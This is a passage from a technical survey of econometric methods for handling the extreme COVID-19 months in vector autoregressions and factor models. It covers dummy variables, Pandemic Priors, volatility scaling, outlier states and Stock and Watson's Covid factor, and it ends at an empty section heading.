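where D(t) is the dummy and d its coefficient. Since d affects only April, least squares sets it to whatever makes April's residual exactly zero:

d = y(April) − c − φ·y(March)

April then adds nothing to the sum of squared residuals, whatever c and φ are. The estimates of c and φ are therefore the values that best fit the other months, the same as if April's equation were left out of the sample. In a VAR, a free dummy for April in every equation does the same for the whole system. The dummy has the small advantage of recording how far each series was from its predicted value.

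April's value still enters later equations as a lag. In the earlier example, 240 ordinary months gave a slope of 0.5, and one extreme pair, −60 followed by +20, changed it to −0.28. If these are the April and May figures, a dummy for April alone leaves the slope at −0.28, because the equation that predicts May is the one that changed it. Adding a dummy for May removes that equation, but June's equation then has +20 as its predictor and carries more weight than all 240 ordinary months together. If June's value is 10, as the old relationship implies, the slope stays at 0.5 and the estimate becomes more precise. If June's value is 0, the slope falls to 0.19.

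The more lags a model has, the longer the extreme values remain as predictors. With 12 lags and dummies for March to August 2020, at least one of those six months is a predictor in every equation from September 2020 to August 2021. Cascaldi-Garcia regards Schorfheide and Song's treatment as essentially the same as free dummies, but dummies leave the actual values in place as lags. Schorfheide and Song treat the excluded months as missing, so their model estimates the values that later equations use as lags.

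Dummies don't solve the problem of the forecast origin either. A forecaster who added a dummy for April 2020 and forecast from that month would still have started from April's value. This matters much less once the extreme months are too old to appear among the lags. Carriero and colleagues tried a separate dummy for every month from March 2020 onwards and got even narrower density forecasts than with the missing-data method.

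### Pandemic Priors

A dummy with an unrestricted coefficient stops a month from influencing the estimates of the model's other coefficients, whereas a month without a dummy gets full weight. The first version of Cascaldi-Garcia's Pandemic Priors, from 2022, had only unrestricted dummies for March to August 2020. The 2023 version also allows any weight in between, by adding a prior that pulls each dummy's coefficient towards zero with a strength set by one parameter, written here as κ.

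To see how κ works, let e be the gap between a month's value and the model's prediction without the dummy. With the prior, the computer chooses d to minimise

(e − d)² + κ²·d²

The solution is d = e/(1 + κ²). Substituting this into the expression gives e²·κ²/(1 + κ²), so the month counts as κ²/(1 + κ²) of an ordinary month in estimating the other coefficients. When κ is close to zero, the dummy absorbs almost the whole gap and the month effectively drops out. A very large κ keeps the dummy close to zero, so the model is effectively an ordinary VAR with a Minnesota prior.

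The last column of this table applies that weight to the equation with the extreme pair, where the true slope is 0.5 (leaving out any prior on the slope itself):

| κ | Standard deviation of the prior on d, in normal shocks | Weight of the month | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.25% | 0.47 |
| 0.075 | 13 | 0.56% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | −0.24 |
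| 5 | 0.2 | 96% | −0.28 |

Economists can set κ by hand, but Cascaldi-Garcia recommends trying 18 values from 0.001 to 5 and keeping the one with the highest marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood is the probability density that the model gives the observed data, averaged over all the coefficients the prior allows. It is lower when κ is too large, because the model then fits the extreme months badly. It also falls when κ is too small, because the prior then allows for much larger shocks than those that occurred. At κ = 0.001, the prior spreads its probability over shocks of up to thousands of standard deviations, which leaves very little for the actual ones.

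For eight US series from January 1975 to December 2022, the best value of κ was 0.05, which gave each of the six months about 1/400 of the normal weight. For the other coefficients, this is the same as assuming that shocks in those months were 20 times their usual size, which is a form of volatility scaling. Cascaldi-Garcia presents the dummies as an improvement on such scaling because each series has its own and can shift by a different amount. The estimated shifts do differ. Share prices moved sharply in March 2020 and then returned to normal, while the labour market series stayed abnormal through August. But with a single κ, each month has the same reduced weight in every equation.

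The same approach can be used to check which months need dummies. For every six-month window in the sample, Cascaldi-Garcia divides the log marginal likelihood with the ordinary prior by the one with nearly free dummies. A ratio below 1 favours dummies if both logs are positive, but favours the ordinary prior if both are negative. The ratio was above 1 for every window before the pandemic, including those near the recessions of 1980 and 2008, where it dipped. It fell below 1 for windows starting between November 2019 and April 2020 and was lowest for March to August 2020.

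In the simulation with known coefficients, the standard estimate missed the true value for the hardest-hit series. Cascaldi-Garcia put dummies on the first 24 periods after the shock. With the best κ, 0.075, the range of estimates included the true value for all four series and was narrower than without dummies. With κ = 0.001, the true value for the hardest-hit series was barely inside the range, so almost unrestricted dummies did worse than dummies that gave the shocked periods a little weight. These results come from one simulated data set, so they are better evidence that the method can work than that 0.075 beats 0.001 in general.

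The dummies also changed the US forecasts made in December 2022. Without them, the model predicted falling employment and an unemployment rate of about 4.5 percent by the end of 2023. With them, it predicted flat employment and a rise in unemployment to about 4 percent. A 2024 revision adds a way of choosing κ by forecast performance.

In any treatment that combines dummies with a Minnesota prior, the distortion that Hartwig found returns if the volatility figures that scale the prior include the spring of 2020.

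Cascaldi-Garcia also compared how the economy responds across models to a sudden worsening of credit conditions. In the unadjusted model, employment falls by about 0.15 percent within two months. With Pandemic Priors, the same fall takes about nine months. Dropping March to June 2020 and scaling up the volatility both produced responses very similar to those with Pandemic Priors. All three methods treat March and April 2020 differently from other months, so Cascaldi-Garcia concludes that those two months caused most of the distortion.

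## Treating the pandemic as a temporary rise in volatility

Dropping the worst months, or giving each a free dummy variable, protects a model's coefficients but tends to make its density forecasts too narrow. A volatility model keeps those months in the sample and assumes that the economy responded to shocks in the usual way but that the shocks were much larger for a while. The months with the largest shocks then get less weight in the estimates, and the density forecasts stay wide while large shocks seem likely. Lenza and Primiceri specified in advance when the volatility rose, while Carriero and colleagues built models that estimate the timing from the data.

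### Scaling the shocks from March 2020

For a single series with one lag, Lenza and Primiceri's model is

y(t) = c + φ·y(t−1) + s(t)·ε(t)

The only new term is s(t), which multiplies the usual shock. In the full VAR, the same s(t) multiplies the shocks to every series. It equals 1 until February 2020 and has a separate, freely estimated value in each of the next three months. After May, the part above 1 shrinks by a fraction 1 − ρ each month, so k months after May

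s = 1 + (s(May) − 1)·ρ^k

With s(May) = 20 and ρ = 0.8, shocks are still 16 times their normal size in June 2020, 5 times in December 2020 and 1.3 times in December 2021.

If the economist knew s(t), the model would be no harder to estimate than an ordinary VAR. Dividing the whole equation by s(t) gives

y(t)/s(t) = c·(1/s(t)) + φ·(y(t−1)/s(t)) + ε(t)

The shocks in this equation have the same variance in every month, so any standard method works on the rescaled data. In least squares, dividing a month's data by s divides its squared residual by s², so a month with s = 20 counts 1/400 as much as an ordinary month. Setting s = 1 treats the month like any other, and as s grows, the month's weight in the estimation approaches zero.

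In the earlier example, 240 ordinary months gave a slope of 0.5, and one extreme pair, −60 followed by +20, changed it to −0.28. Scaling that pair has this effect:

| s for the extreme pair | Sum of x·y | Sum of x² | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1,080 | 3,840 | −0.28 |
| 5 | 72 | 384 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 117 | 249 | 0.47 |
| 70 | 119.8 | 240.7 | 0.50 |

At s = 20, the pair adds only −3 to the first sum and 9 to the second, instead of −1,200 and 3,600. The exact value of s matters little once it is large. If the right value is 70, using 20 still gives nearly the same slope, but using 5 does not.

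Scaling gives less protection against extreme values that enter later equations as lags. The method divides a lagged value by the s of the month being predicted, not the month the value comes from. Lenza and Primiceri's VAR has 13 lags, so the collapse of April 2020 remains a predictor until May 2021. With the decay above, s is only 2.3 by then, so that month's equation has about a fifth of the normal weight. The April figures can distort the coefficients even a year later, unless the economy was still responding to the collapse in the usual way.

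### Estimating the size of the shocks

It may seem odd to estimate three separate values of s from three months of data, but each month supplies a forecast error for every series in the VAR. For one month and n series, the likelihood depends on s through

s^(−n) · exp(−Q/(2s²))

where Q is the sum of the squared forecast errors, measured in normal standard deviations and adjusted for the correlations between series. A larger s makes big errors less improbable, but it also spreads the probability over a wider range, hence the factor s^(−n). The expression is largest when s² = Q/n. If the other parameters are known, the best estimate of s is therefore just the typical size of that month's errors.

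In practice the other parameters are unknown too, and their estimates depend on s, so Lenza and Primiceri estimated everything together. The marginal likelihood has an exact formula for any given values of s, ρ and the strength of the Minnesota prior, so the computer has to explore only those few parameters, not the hundreds of coefficients. They gave each s a prior under which the probability of exceeding any value x is 1/x, so a value above 70 had a prior probability of 1 in 70. They also showed how to estimate the model by maximum likelihood, without priors.

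The estimates of s were about 17 for March 2020, 70 for April and 20 for May. April therefore counted about 1/4,900 as much as an ordinary month, and all three months together counted less than 1 percent as much as a single ordinary month.

The data ended in May 2020 and so contained no information about ρ. Lenza and Primiceri used a prior centred on ρ = 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and expected later users to update it. They also warned that a second wave might require extending the model, since a smooth decay does not allow volatility to jump again.

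### Similar coefficients, wider forecasts

In their first application, Lenza and Primiceri traced what usually follows a surprise rise in unemployment. Employment and consumption fell and then partly recovered, and prices came under some downward pressure. The responses were very similar to those from a VAR that left out March, April and May 2020, as expected, since those months had so little weight. Lenza and Primiceri accepted that dropping them was a reasonable way to estimate coefficients. Schorfheide and Song similarly called excluding a few months a promising alternative to sophisticated outlier modelling.

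In their second application, Lenza and Primiceri took the unemployment path from the June 2020 Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters as given and forecast the other series. The survey put unemployment at 9 percent at the end of 2020 and 7 percent a year later, which was too pessimistic, as unemployment was already below 7 percent in October 2020. The version with scaled shocks and the version estimated on data up to February 2020 gave broadly similar central forecasts, though the scaled version had consumption rebounding faster. The widths of their forecast intervals differed much more. The version estimated without the pandemic months gave very narrow intervals for consumption at short horizons, because it left out the uncertainty added in the spring of 2020.

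In their 2020 working paper, Lenza and Primiceri wrote that disregarding the recent data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". In the abstract of the published article, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they wrote only that it "may underestimate uncertainty". Their advice about coefficients stayed the same. The weaker wording is easier to defend because the extra width in the 2020 forecasts came from the assumed value of ρ, not from data after May.

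Later estimates of ρ vary a lot. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) applies the same kind of scaling to the common factors behind quarterly euro-area data and reports a decay parameter of about 0.98, at which the extra volatility would take more than eight years to halve. At 0.8 a month, it halves in about three months. The paper warns that quarterly data don't allow a precise estimate of this parameter. A decay of 0.8 a month is about 0.5 a quarter, so nearly all of the extra volatility would disappear within four or five observations. Still, a value of 0.98 is hard to reconcile with a brief burst of volatility, and a forecaster who used it would publish very wide intervals for years.

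The method has remained in use since 2020. *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* (2026) compares the forecasts of 19 models from the end of 2020 onwards, and one of those models includes the method.

### Why ordinary stochastic volatility makes a spike last

Economists were already using models with changing volatility before the pandemic. In a standard stochastic volatility model, each series has its own shock variance λ, whose logarithm follows a random walk:

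log λ(t) = log λ(t−1) + η(t)

where η is a random change that averages zero. This suits slow movements, such as the long decline in US volatility after the early 1980s. But the best forecast of a random walk is its latest value at every horizon. If shocks in April are 30 times their usual size, the model predicts shocks of about that size in May, in December and two years later.

Lenza and Primiceri raised a different problem. An ordinary stochastic volatility model uses past data to estimate how quickly volatility can change. If volatility has never changed by more than a factor of two or three from one month to the next, the model will not easily capture a 70-fold jump. It can therefore understate a sudden spike and then exaggerate how long it lasts.

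In Carriero and colleagues' estimates for US payroll growth with ordinary stochastic volatility, the estimated standard deviation of the shocks rose from below 10 annualised percentage points to nearly 60 in April 2020. It was still around 20 in estimates using data through September. For forecasts made in March, April and June 2020, the stochastic-volatility model's intervals were typically wider than those from a constant-volatility model, even though the latter treated the collapse as normal behaviour.

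### Adding outlier states

Carriero and colleagues therefore added a second source of volatility that lasts only one month. They multiplied each series' shock by a further factor o, with this distribution:

- o = 1 with probability 1 − p
- o is uniform between 2 and 20 with probability p

The economist doesn't specify any dates. The model estimates p for each series and the probability that each month was an outlier. Because o is independent from month to month, a huge value in April has no effect on the forecast for May. The random walk in λ still captures longer-lasting changes.

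The prior sets the average frequency of outliers at one every four years, or p = 1/48. At that rate, the possibility of an outlier roughly doubles the standard deviation of the forecast, because o² averages 148 when an outlier occurs. But it widens the central 68 percent interval by only about 3 percent. The forecast distribution therefore has a narrow centre and long tails, which suits data in which most months are ordinary and a few are extreme.

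Stock and Watson's 2016 model of inflation included a similar factor, with a range of 2 to 10. *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* (Chan, 2023) explains that Carriero and colleagues raised the upper limit to 20 because of the extreme movements at the onset of the pandemic. So although the model finds the dates by itself, Carriero and colleagues set one of its limits with the pandemic in mind.

Carriero and colleagues' preferred version also has Student-t errors, which produce moderately extreme values more often than normal errors do, especially when a parameter called the degrees of freedom is low. With 3 degrees of freedom, about 1 shock in 36 is more than four times its usual scale, compared with 1 in 16,000 for a normal distribution. Above 20 or so degrees of freedom, the two distributions are hard to tell apart. Because the Student-t errors can account for small outliers, the prior frequency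 of large ones is lowered to one every ten years.

They estimated these models on the same 16 monthly US series they used to test the missing-data method, including real income, consumption, payrolls, wages, prices, share prices and long-term bond yields. They left out the Federal Reserve's policy rate because it had stayed near zero for years at a time.

Outliers were fairly common in some series before 2020. Industrial production had one in December 1959, when output rebounded after a steel strike. In the version without Student-t errors, the estimated frequency of large outliers ranged from about 0.3 percent of months for housing starts to 3.2 percent for real income. In the version with Student-t errors, the estimated degrees of freedom were 3 for about half of the series. In April 2020, government transfers raised real income by about 12 percent, three times the previous record.

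For payroll growth, the stochastic volatility model that allows for outliers put total volatility in April 2020 at about 90, compared with 60 in the ordinary model, but attributed most of the jump to an outlier. The persistent part peaked at roughly 12, still up to eight times its level at the start of the year, so the model treated the pandemic as more than a one-month event. Its forecast intervals were much narrower than those from the ordinary model.

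The point forecasts were another matter. With data up to April 2020, the median forecasts of annualised payroll growth in May were:

| Model | Forecast for May 2020 |
|---|---|
| Constant volatility | −136% |
| Stochastic volatility | −17.8% |
| Outlier states and Student-t errors | −20.1% |

Payrolls rose in May. Both models with changing volatility avoided the implausible forecast because they gave April little weight when estimating the coefficients. All three forecasts still started from April's collapse. The missing-data method avoids this problem, but using outlier states does not.

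### One scale or many

Lenza and Primiceri considered the common s a reasonable approximation when every series was breaking records. Carriero and colleagues tried a common outlier factor in place of separate ones and found no advantage. It identified March to June 2020 and almost nothing else since 1959, so it missed the strikes, tax changes and other events that affect one series at a time. These omissions matter less to someone who only wants to deal with the pandemic.

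More general evidence suggests that a common scale does little harm by itself. *Comparing Stochastic Volatility Specifications for Large Bayesian VARs* (Chan, 2021) compared one shared stochastic volatility with separate ones for 15 quarterly US series. The log marginal likelihood was −6,618 with the shared volatility and −6,443 with separate ones, a very large difference. But the separate version also had a more flexible prior, which could shrink the coefficients on other variables' lags more strongly than those on a variable's own lags. When Chan removed this flexibility, the separate version scored −6,620, slightly worse than the shared one. Lenza and Primiceri's exact formula depends on the less flexible kind of prior, so the prior probably harms their method more than the common s does.

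A common scale also makes estimation faster. With dozens of series, according to Chan, it can take minutes where other volatility models take hours.

Another difference is that results from Carriero and colleagues' models can depend on the order in which the economist lists the series. Chan describes a four-variable study in which reordering barely changed the point forecasts but could change the density forecasts substantially. That would be a problem here because better density forecasts are the main reason to use these models. But Carriero and colleagues found mostly small effects when they tried 640 random orderings at each of four forecast origins between December 2019 and March 2021.

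### How well the models fit

Carriero and colleagues judged one year of pandemic data too short for a meaningful comparison of average forecast errors. They instead relied on the one-month log density score that they also used for the missing-data method. These are the results relative to ordinary stochastic volatility, where a positive number means a better fit:

| Period | Outlier states | Outlier states and Student-t errors | Constant volatility |
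|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1984 | +33 | +8 | −250 |
| 1985–2007 | −10 | −42 | −385 |
| 2008–2014 | +30 | +22 | −236 |
| March 2020 – February 2021 | +233 | +225 | −8,167 |
| July 2020 – February 2021 only | −1 | +3 | −618 |

Constant volatility did worst in every period, including the calm years from 1985 to 2007, so the case for some form of changing volatility doesn't depend on the pandemic.

Almost all the advantage of outlier states over the ordinary model in the pandemic year came from March to June 2020, when they gave a higher probability to movements that were nearly impossible under the ordinary model. From July onwards they were no better at predicting the next month, even though the ordinary model's volatility was still high. In the calm years they did slightly worse, because they allowed for extremes that rarely occurred.

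The one-month scores are also little guide to longer forecasts, for which the persistence of volatility should matter most. Carriero and colleagues therefore compared forecasts up to 24 months ahead, made every month from January 1975 to December 2017. They tested the version with Student-t errors against ordinary stochastic volatility, again the benchmark. The two models had nearly the same RMSFE for most series and horizons.

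For the density forecasts, they used the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a forecast distribution is from the outcome and is less sensitive to extreme outcomes than the log density. One month ahead, the two models were about equal. Two years ahead, the version with outliers had clearly lower (better) scores for many series:

| Series | Improvement in density forecasts two years ahead |
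|---|---|
| Real income | 15% |
| Industrial production | 12% |
| Consumption | 10% |
| Payrolls | 9% |
| Consumer prices | 3% |
| Unemployment rate | 2% (not statistically significant) |
| Five-year bond yield | 0% |

This is better evidence for the method than the pandemic scores, because it covers 43 years and doesn't depend on a few extreme months. However, the forecasts used data as revised by April 2021, not the figures available at the time, so a forecaster working in real time might have gained less from the method.

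The version with only outlier states fit better one month ahead, but adding Student-t errors gave modestly better density forecasts at long horizons. Carriero and colleagues recommended the version with Student-t errors because their aim was forecasting.

### The assumption of fixed coefficients

All of these models keep the coefficients constant through 2020 and afterwards, which rules out a lasting break in how the economy responds to shocks. If there was one, a volatility model would treat the resulting forecast errors as larger shocks and give less weight to the months that contained evidence of the break. In the example with s = 20, the estimated slope is 0.47 whether the −60 and +20 were noise around the old relationship or the first sign of a new one.

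The loss of evidence extends beyond the spring of 2020. With s at 17, 70 and 20 for the first three months and ρ at 0.8 after that, the 24 months from March 2020 to February 2022 carry about as much weight as five ordinary months if the predictors vary as much as usual. Suppose the slope fell permanently from 0.5 to 0.2 in March 2020. With 240 months of earlier data, the model would still estimate it at 0.49 two years later. Giving the new months full weight would lower the estimate only to 0.47, because a single slope has to fit all 22 years. Down-weighting therefore makes a lasting break harder to see, but the assumption of one fixed slope hides it more.

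In August 2020, Lenza and Primiceri wrote that it was too early to tell whether the shocks would spread through the economy in the usual way, and that finding out would take much more data. They argued that the extreme months would distort the estimates even if the usual pattern held, so forecasters needed some way to handle those months in the meantime.

Carriero and colleagues also considered the sample since March 2020 too short for a formal test of stability, so they instead re-estimated each model as new data arrived, from January 2020 to early 2021. They divided the change in each coefficient by its margin of uncertainty in January 2020. Some coefficients changed considerably in the models with constant volatility, especially for measures of economic activity, but the vast majority barely moved in the models that allowed volatility to change.

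The result shows that an economist can account for the pandemic data without changing most of the coefficients, but it is weak evidence that the relationships in the economy stayed the same. The models gave little weight to the new months, and even at full weight, about a year of new data would have been unlikely to move estimates based on six decades by much. In the models with outlier states, however, the intercepts of some series did change. A new intercept moves the long-run mean, so this could be an early sign of a location shift. It could also be an effect of the extreme months that the outlier states failed to absorb.

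A more practical defence of stable coefficients is that letting them vary can make estimates worse. *Exploring Monetary Policy Shocks with Large-Scale Bayesian VARs* (2025) argues that varying every coefficient in a large VAR would lead to serious estimation error, and that models with drifting coefficients may still handle the Covid outliers badly. It also cites Sims and Zha (2006), who found clear changes in volatility in US data but very little change in the coefficients. This is a good reason to start from stable coefficients, but their data long predate the pandemic. Carriero and colleagues note that their outlier states would also work in a VAR whose coefficients change over time, so a forecaster who doubts that the coefficients are stable can let them vary and still protect the model against extreme months.

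## Treating the pandemic as a new kind of shock

In 2020, spending on services collapsed while purchases of durable goods soon rose, the reverse of a normal recession. This pattern suggests that the shocks differed from ordinary ones in more than size, which is the only difference volatility models allow for. An economist can account for this by adding a new shock with its own pattern of effects, without changing any of the model's existing coefficients.

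The Richmond Fed (2021) argued for treating the pandemic as a new kind of shock. It criticized a method that widened the forecast bands early in the pandemic but did not change the types of shock or how they spread through the economy. With this method, the model did not predict how quickly unemployment would fall.

### A Covid shock built from ordinary ones

Primiceri and Tambalotti (2020), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting in the Time of COVID-19*, had only two months of pandemic data. They estimated a VAR with 13 lags on six monthly US series (employment, unemployment, consumption, industrial production and two price indices) from December 1988 to February 2020, then made three assumptions:

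1. The Covid shock caused all the forecast errors of March and April 2020.
2. It would spread through the economy like the mixture of ordinary shocks that produces the same errors.
3. The course of the epidemic would then modify this spread, along a path that the forecaster chooses.

To illustrate the second assumption, suppose a typical demand shock raises unemployment by 5 and lowers inflation by 1, while a supply shock raises both by 1. If unemployment rises by 11 and inflation falls by 1, two demand shocks and one supply shock reproduce the errors exactly. Forecasters don't have to work out the mixture, because a VAR forecast depends only on the errors.

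With only the first two assumptions, the model forecast a Great Depression or worse, because ordinary recessions tend to deepen for months before they improve. The third assumption was meant to fix this. In the baseline scenario, the intensity of the epidemic j months after March 2020, relative to April, is 1/(1 + e^(j − 5.5)), which is 97 percent in May, 62 percent in August and 18 percent in October. Primiceri and Tambalotti estimated that the forces behind an ordinary recession lose about 10 percent of their strength each month, so the model adds a further shock whenever the epidemic fades at a different pace. The added shock is 0.97 − 0.90 = 0.07 for May, which is a little more bad news, and 0.38 − 0.56 = −0.18 for September, which is good news.

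In the baseline forecast, employment fell until August and unemployment rose above 20 percent. In an optimistic scenario, with the epidemic over by September, unemployment peaked near 15 percent. A pessimistic scenario added a second wave in February 2021, as bad as the first in April 2020.

The epidemic turned out more like the pessimistic scenario, with about 95,000 US deaths in January 2021 against 55,000 in April 2020. Yet unemployment peaked in April and had more than halved by October. So the main problem was probably the assumed link from the virus to the economy, rather than the guess about the virus. Adding the number of workers on temporary layoff to the VAR barely changed the forecasts, perhaps because the data since 1988 contained no comparable wave of temporary layoffs. Primiceri and Tambalotti warned that their assumptions were unusually strong, and they emphasized stating them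 openly more than the forecasts themselves.

### Cleaning the data with pandemic indicators

Forecasters can use data on Covid to separate its effects from those of ordinary shocks. Ng (2021), in *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations after COVID-19*, regressed each series in a large monthly US data set on Covid indicators and kept the part that the indicators did not explain. Without adjustment, the main real-activity factor in these data was 19 standard deviations from its mean in March 2020, compared with four in the financial crisis. A standard outlier correction still left it 13 standard deviations below its mean.

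The indicators are monthly changes in the logarithm of new cases, hospital admissions or deaths. Recorded US cases went from 16 in February 2020 to 196,830 in March and 876,304 in April, which gives values of 9.4 for March and 1.5 for April. The indicator is therefore very large at the outbreak and modest afterwards, even during the much larger winter wave. Its March value also depends on very small February counts. No hospital admissions were recorded that month, and Ng replaced the zero with 1 because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

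Ng tried four versions of the regression, which differ in how they treat March and April. One attributes all of April's fall to economic causes, and the real-activity factor still drops sharply that month after cleaning. The other three allow the March outbreak to explain April's fall, and the sharp drop disappears. Whether the cleaned data show an ordinary recession alongside the pandemic's effects therefore depends on how the regression treats April.

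Overfitting is another concern. The regressions fit four or five coefficients to the ten months from March to December 2020. Even if a series were pure noise, this would remove 40 to 50 percent of its variation on average, so the cleaned data may look less volatile than the economy was.

Ng also found that, once a VAR controls for Covid, its responses to ordinary economic shocks are similar to those estimated from pre-2020 data. The responses to a Covid shock are much larger but shorter-lived. This is consistent with the old relationships having survived, though ten months of new data could hardly have changed the estimates much.

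*Time Series Estimation of the Dynamic Effects of Disaster-Type Shock* (2021) warns that removing Covid effects from each series once and then running a VAR is not the same as adding the Covid indicators to every equation, because each lag needs cleaning too. With eight series and 12 lags, this takes 104 regressions instead of eight. Removing Covid effects beforehand also assumes no feedback from the economy to the virus, such as infections that spread because people have gone back to work.

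### One extra factor in 128 series

Stock and Watson estimated the new shock from economic data alone. Their model is

Y(t) = Λ·F(t) + Γ·C(t) + u(t)

This is the ordinary dynamic factor model, with three factors F and their loadings Λ, plus a Covid factor C that is zero before March 2020. Γ measures how strongly each series responds to C.

The 128 monthly series cover consumption, employment, industrial production, income, housing, and orders and inventories. Stock and Watson used 77 of them to estimate the factors, leaving out totals that merely add up other series. The estimation has three steps:

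1. Estimate F and Λ on data from January 1970 to February 2020.
2. Keep Λ fixed. For each later month, find the values of F that best fit that month's data across all the series.
3. Subtract Λ·F and extract the strongest common movement from what remains. This gives C and Γ.

In a made-up example with two series and one usual factor, F, durable goods normally respond to the factor twice as strongly as services, so their loadings are 2 and 1. In April, durable goods fall by 10 standard deviations and services by 40. The best-fitting value of F is (2 × (−10) + 1 × (−40))/(2² + 1²) = −12.

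| | Observed | Explained by F | Left for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable goods | −10 | −24 | +14 |
| Services | −40 | −12 | −28 |

The usual factor predicts too large a fall in durable goods and too small a fall in services, and the Covid factor accounts for the difference. The real estimates show the same pattern. Relative to what the usual factors implied for April 2020, the Covid factor lowered spending on health care by 60 standard deviations and on restaurants and hotels by 40. It raised spending on recreational goods by 16 and on furnishings by 13.

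From March to July 2020, adding C explained over 60 percent more of the variation across the series in a given month. From 2022 its contribution was below 10 percent, and in 2023 it was practically zero.

This decline matters because the method cannot at first distinguish a new shock from a change in the old loadings, since either would leave variation that Λ·F doesn't explain. If the loadings had changed permanently, the unexplained variation should have persisted, but it mostly faded. The evidence would be stronger if 2023 and 2024 had been less calm, since loadings hardly matter when the factors barely move.

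Other forecasters can approximate C without estimating a factor model. C closely follows the monthly growth of goods spending minus 13.5 times the monthly growth of services spending, a series that moved only moderately over the business cycle before 2020. Forecasters could add this series to a VAR as a predictor.

### The Covid shock and deaths

The Covid factor, C, measures only the unusual part of the pandemic's effect. The pandemic also hit the economy in familiar ways, by reducing demand and keeping people from work, and these effects appear in F. To measure the total effect, Stock and Watson assumed that the pandemic could affect the economy within the same month, but ordinary economic shocks could affect C only later. They reasoned that someone who receives a stimulus cheque may go out to dinner and become infected, but any resulting death would come weeks afterwards.

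On this basis, the Covid shock explains 95 percent of the variation in the unemployment rate from March 2020 to December 2021. It explains 97 percent for employment growth and 75 percent for consumption, but only 37 percent for durable goods. The high figures are less impressive than they look because a few months in the spring of 2020 account for most of the variation, and a model with five coefficients for the effect of the shock on each usual factor should be expected to fit those months closely.

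The link to deaths is better evidence, because Stock and Watson used no health data in the estimation. The estimated shock nonetheless rises and falls with the waves of Covid deaths. Its sensitivity to deaths declined:

| Eight months beginning | Change in the shock per unit of deaths |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | 0.083 |
| November 2020 | 0.027 |
| July 2021 | 0.025 |
| March 2022 | 0.013 |

Each estimate rests on only eight observations, so the values are uncertain, and Stock and Watson gave no standard errors. The decline in sensitivity makes sense, given masks, growing fatigue with precautions and, later, vaccines. It may also explain why Primiceri and Tambalotti's forecasts were too pessimistic. A forecaster who predicted deaths perfectly but used the sensitivity from spring 2020 would have overstated the effect of the winter wave about threefold.

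People's response to the virus changed a great deal. In a model that predicts output from deaths, this would be a large change in a slope coefficient. Stock and Watson instead count it as a series of smaller shocks. That is a reasonable choice, but it means the economy they call "unchanged" includes this change in behavior.

### Did the old dynamics return?

Stock and Watson also checked whether the usual loadings, Λ, were the same after the pandemic. For each of the 128 series, they used Andrews's end-of-sample test to compare January 1985 to February 2020 with March 2023 to September 2024. The test rejected stability for five series at the 5 percent level and 11 at the 10 percent level. If nothing had changed, chance would produce about six and 13 rejections. The five were a mixed group, including health care spending, jobs in the information sector and housing permits in the Northeast.

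The tests have low power because they use only 19 months of new data. The main factor explains, on average, 13 percent of the variation in a series. If a typical series lost its link to that factor completely, a test of all three loadings would detect the change only about 30 percent of the time, assuming independent errors and factors that vary as much as before. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence that a given series' loadings stayed the same.

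The 128 results are more informative together. If every series had lost that link, we would expect nearly 40 rejections, but there were five. If every link had only halved, we would expect around 13, and the actual count could easily be much lower because the series move together. The tests are therefore good evidence against a wholesale change in the loadings but weak evidence against a moderate one.

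To see whether shocks also spread through time as before, Stock and Watson estimated a small VAR on the first two factors in different periods. Three of the four responses were similar before and after the pandemic. The exception was the response of the consumption factor to its own shocks, which faded faster than before. The size of the shocks returned almost exactly to normal:

| Standard deviation of the shocks | Employment factor | Consumption factor |
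|---|---|---|
| January 1985 – February 2020 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| March 2020 – September 2024 | 0.43 | 1.24 |
| July 2021 – September 2024 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

These results suggest another possible explanation for the breaks that Horváth, Rice and Zhao found in US GDP growth and employment. Their model had no separate Covid factor, so a temporary new shock could have shown up as a change in its coefficients. This explanation is plausible but has not been demonstrated, because the two studies use different series and methods.

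In a published comment on Stock and Watson's paper, Lucrezia Reichlin added evidence from a nowcasting model for US GDP that kept its pre-pandemic coefficients and only took in new data. Its root mean squared forecast error over rolling four-quarter periods rose sharply in 2020, fell quickly by the end of 2021 and was back at its earlier level by the end of 2023. This is perhaps the most useful result for forecasters, because it tests the old coefficients on the task they were estimated for.

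Trend growth also looks similar. Stock and Watson put it at 2.42 percent a year for GDP at the end of 2019 and 2.51 percent in the third quarter of 2024. But they estimated the trend with a weighted average in which each quarter counts 5 percent less than the next. About 38 percent of the weight in the 2024 figure is on data from before 2020, so some of the similarity comes from using the same data in both estimates.

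All of this concerns real activity. The 128 series include no interest rates or price indices, so we cannot use them to judge whether inflation behaves as it used to. Some things did change. New business formation, for example, was still unusually high in early 2025.

### What a return to trend implies

US output regained its pre-recession trend, while euro-area output did not. This difference is a poor test of whether the pre-pandemic relationships between economic variables survived, though it may suggest that the pandemic's effect on output was temporary in the United States and permanent in Europe.

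If GDP has a stochastic trend, one bad shock can permanently lower its level without changing any coefficient. Earlier US recessions left lasting shortfalls. A model with unchanged coefficients might well predict a lasting shortfall in the euro area too, so the American recovery needs explaining more than the euro area's shortfall does.

Stock and Watson attribute part of consumption's return to trend to government spending. In their estimates, the fading of the Covid shock accounts for most of the return, but on its own it would have left consumption permanently lower. Two apparently ordinary shocks to consumption closed the gap in January and March 2021, when the government sent out payments of $600 and up to $1,400 per person. The second shock was about 2.5 times the first, close to the ratio of the payments. With the consumption shocks from January through March set to zero, consumption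 at the end of 2022 would have been roughly 5 percent lower.

That estimate holds only if nothing else important affected consumption in early 2021. Reichlin doubted that it could be read as causal, because the labour market and productivity were also changing. Steven Davis pointed out that many people had left the labour force over health concerns and returned by early 2023, which could explain some of the recovery credited to the stimulus.

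David Romer's more basic objection was that the spending packages were responses to the pandemic, so it is odd to treat them as separate shocks that happened to offset it. The pandemic's effect on US output was temporary if we include the policy response, but partly permanent if we don't. Europe's weaker recovery fits the view that stimulus mattered, but the euro area also had an energy crisis after Russia invaded Ukraine.

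A forecaster in 2020 thus had to make separate judgements about the coefficients and the level of output, because the old relationships could resume without output returning to its old path.

### Restriction indices as predictors

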